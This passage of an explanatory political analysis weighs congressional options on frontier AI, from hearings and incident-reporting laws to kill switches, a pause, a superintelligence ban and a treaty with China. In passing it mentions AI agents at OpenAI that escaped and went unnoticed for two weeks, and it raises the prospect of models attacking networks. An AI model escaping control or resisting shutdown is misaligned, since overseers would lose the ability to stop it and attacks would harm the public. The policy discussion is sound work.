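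Democrats could blame Republican leaders for much of this because the majority decides which bills get a vote, but from January Democrats will be the majority. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to become speaker, and his party is preparing an agenda for its first 100 days. *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (Colvin and Mascaro, 2026) reports plans for swift votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits, and for investigations of Trump and his administration. Tom Suozzi, a centrist Democrat from New York, thought the party should spend 75 percent of its time on affordability and 25 percent on accountability.

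That would leave little time for a long fight over superintelligence, though AI bills could fit under both headings. Data centers affect electric bills, and a committee investigating the administration could ask whether AI companies have carried out the audits they promised Trump in September. If Jeffries declined to schedule the Sanders–Casar bill, its supporters could force a House vote by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition, but some members might be reluctant to sign and annoy the new speaker.

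Committee chairs will matter too, and two of the most likely ones have spoken about AI. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair. Elizabeth Warren holds the same position on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls, and has promised to fight for limits on AI development in the new Congress. Neither senator's statements amount to support for El-Sayed's pause, but both could give him a sympathetic hearing and schedule votes on weaker bills.

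The Republicans most worried about AI disagree on what to do. Hawley wants testing, Nathaniel Moran wants a kill switch and incident reports, and Mast wants to keep chips from China. None of their bills would stop American companies from training new models. Tim Scott, who now chairs the Banking Committee, does not want the United States to sit out the AI race, and most of his Republican colleagues probably agree.

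The White House is further from El-Sayed than many members of Congress are. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in mid-September as still opposed to regulation. A week later, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported. That same week, technology executives were asking the United Nations to act, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), so Trump was more hostile to international rules than some of the companies that would have to follow them.

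In its December 3 warning about encryption, which Stanton reported, the administration asked for better defenses rather than slower development. Trump could still change his mind, as he has on other technology issues, such as banning TikTok. Until he does, he would probably veto a pause.

### From hearings to a treaty

Hearings are the easiest step for Congress. A committee chair can schedule one without 60 Senate votes or Trump's signature, and committees can subpoena documents and witnesses. They could question OpenAI's engineers about the two weeks in which nobody noticed the escaped agents. Hearings could produce the evidence that hesitant senators say they need, though they don't restrain anyone directly.

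A law on incident reporting comes next. It would cost companies little and would not slow their research, and Moran has already promoted a version of it. Congress also set a precedent in 2022, when it required operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. Gary Peters, whose seat El-Sayed is taking, helped write that law, which passed as part of a large spending bill. But the federal cybersecurity agency then missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rules. If a pause had depended on those rules, it would have lasted more than three years.

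Mandatory testing would be harder but still possible. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a Republican sponsor, and Anthropic has asked for a testing law that could block unsafe models. The main difficulty may be that many other Republicans favor a single national standard and would probably want Congress to override state AI laws such as California's in return for their support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a temporary ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so adding an override to a testing bill could lose as many votes as it gained.

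It is hard to say whether a shutdown law would be easier to pass than a testing law. It should be easier in one respect, because a kill switch does nothing to a company's business until an emergency. But the law would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to switch off a private company's main product. Republicans who distrust regulators and Democrats who distrust this administration could both object to that. A senator might worry that officials would use the power against a company that had criticized the president. Having judges review each order could reduce that danger, though they would have to act very fast if a model were already attacking other computers.

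A temporary pause would be much harder to pass than these four measures. It would stop some of the country's most valuable companies from doing their main work, and senators would hear objections from constituents with retirement savings. It would also need Trump's signature or a veto-proof majority, and its known supporters are a small fraction of the votes needed for either route. A shorter, narrower pause would have better prospects. Congress could limit it to the largest training runs and have it expire after six months unless both chambers voted to extend it. The expiration date would address the fear that a slow or hostile agency might keep the pause in place for years, but it would also let companies wait for the deadline.

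A disaster could win votes for a pause faster than arguments could. The Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If AI agents shut down a hospital network or a power grid, members who now avoid the subject might vote for a pause within weeks. Laws written soon after a disaster are often bad, so it makes sense to work out the definitions beforehand, even for a bill that has no chance of passing in 2027.

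The permanent ban could be harder or easier to pass than the pause, depending on how it defines superintelligence. No company sells a system that could overthrow the government, so a senator could vote to ban one without hurting any business in their state. A ban that narrow might even attract people who oppose a pause. El-Sayed's version is much broader. His ban on recursive self-improvement would affect research that companies are doing now, and a permanent ban would alarm investors more than a six-month wait. Opponents could also describe the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a ban on AI itself, because Trump's order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI.

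A treaty that stopped frontier AI in both the United States and China would be the hardest to achieve, mainly because the president would have to negotiate it and China would have to agree before the Senate could vote. Congress can't make a president negotiate. The Sanders–Casar bill would require its new department to pursue international agreements with the State Department, but Trump or a successor could comply without seriously seeking one. If Trump did negotiate a treaty, getting it approved might be easier than passing a ban, because many Republicans would follow him. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5, but it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, when a Democratic president faced a Republican majority and the treaty won only 48 votes.

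Smaller agreements with China don't need Senate approval. Presidents often make executive agreements on their own authority, and a hotline for AI incidents could be one. The next president could easily undo such an agreement, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban, but it could come years before a stronger one.

The earliest realistic date for a broad pause is probably January 2029, when Trump's term ends, unless he changes his mind or there is a disaster. At the pace METR has measured, the length of the tasks that models can do would grow about a hundredfold in two years. Even if progress is slower, a bill suited to today's models may no longer make sense by the time a president is willing to sign it.

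### What one new senator can do

El-Sayed's influence will depend partly on his committee assignments, which should become clear in January, since the parties usually settle them around the start of a new Congress. Commerce or Banking would give him the most direct role in AI legislation. The health and labor committee, where Sanders, an independent, leads the Democratic side, would suit his background as an epidemiologist. That committee could examine medical uses of AI and the loss of jobs but would have less say over frontier laboratories.

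On any of these committees, he could question witnesses in public and under oath. First-term senators in the majority sometimes chair subcommittees, and as a chair he could choose the subject of a hearing and invite people like Coxon. He could ask an executive a narrow question that is hard to evade, such as how long the company would need to find and stop every running copy of its newest model. The answer would either be reassuring or strengthen his case for shutdown drills.

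He could also use a *hold*, a senator's warning that he will object if leaders try to move a bill or a nominee without a full debate. The Senate handles so much business by unanimous consent that one objection can delay it for days. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a first-term Republican from Alabama, held up more than 400 military promotions for most of the year to protest a Pentagon policy on abortion. He angered many in his own party and eventually gave up without changing the policy.

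El-Sayed might use a hold for something smaller, such as getting the Commerce Department to release information about chip exports before the Senate confirms one of its nominees, but a hold can't make a company stop training a model. It would disrupt a schedule that his own party controls, and a hold on one nominee is less effective now that the Senate can confirm many in a single vote, as it has been able to do since 2025.

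Amendments are a better way to get something into law. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and senators try to attach hundreds of unrelated or loosely related proposals to it. El-Sayed could propose that the Pentagon buy AI only from companies that report breaches within 24 hours and hold regular shutdown drills. The rule would apply to companies that want military contracts, probably including most of the large ones. It would also be politically harder for Trump to veto a defense bill than a bill about AI alone, though he has vetoed a defense bill before.

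El-Sayed's greatest strength may be public argument, because he has a large following on the left and a gift for explaining technical subjects in terms of health. But he will need to persuade senators who don't share his views on billionaires. Slotkin reached a similar position on a pause on national security grounds, which are more likely to move Republicans than his reasons are. If he let her lead on the pause and supported bills that fall short of it, he might win more votes in the Senate, though he would get less credit.

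He could also find out how many senators agree with him. When the Senate debates its annual budget resolution, any member can demand votes on amendments, and senators often use nonbinding ones to put their colleagues on record. El-Sayed could write one supporting a pause on frontier AI, and the vote would show him which senators he needs to persuade. But if it lost by 85 votes to 15, it could also convince other senators that they can safely ignore the idea.
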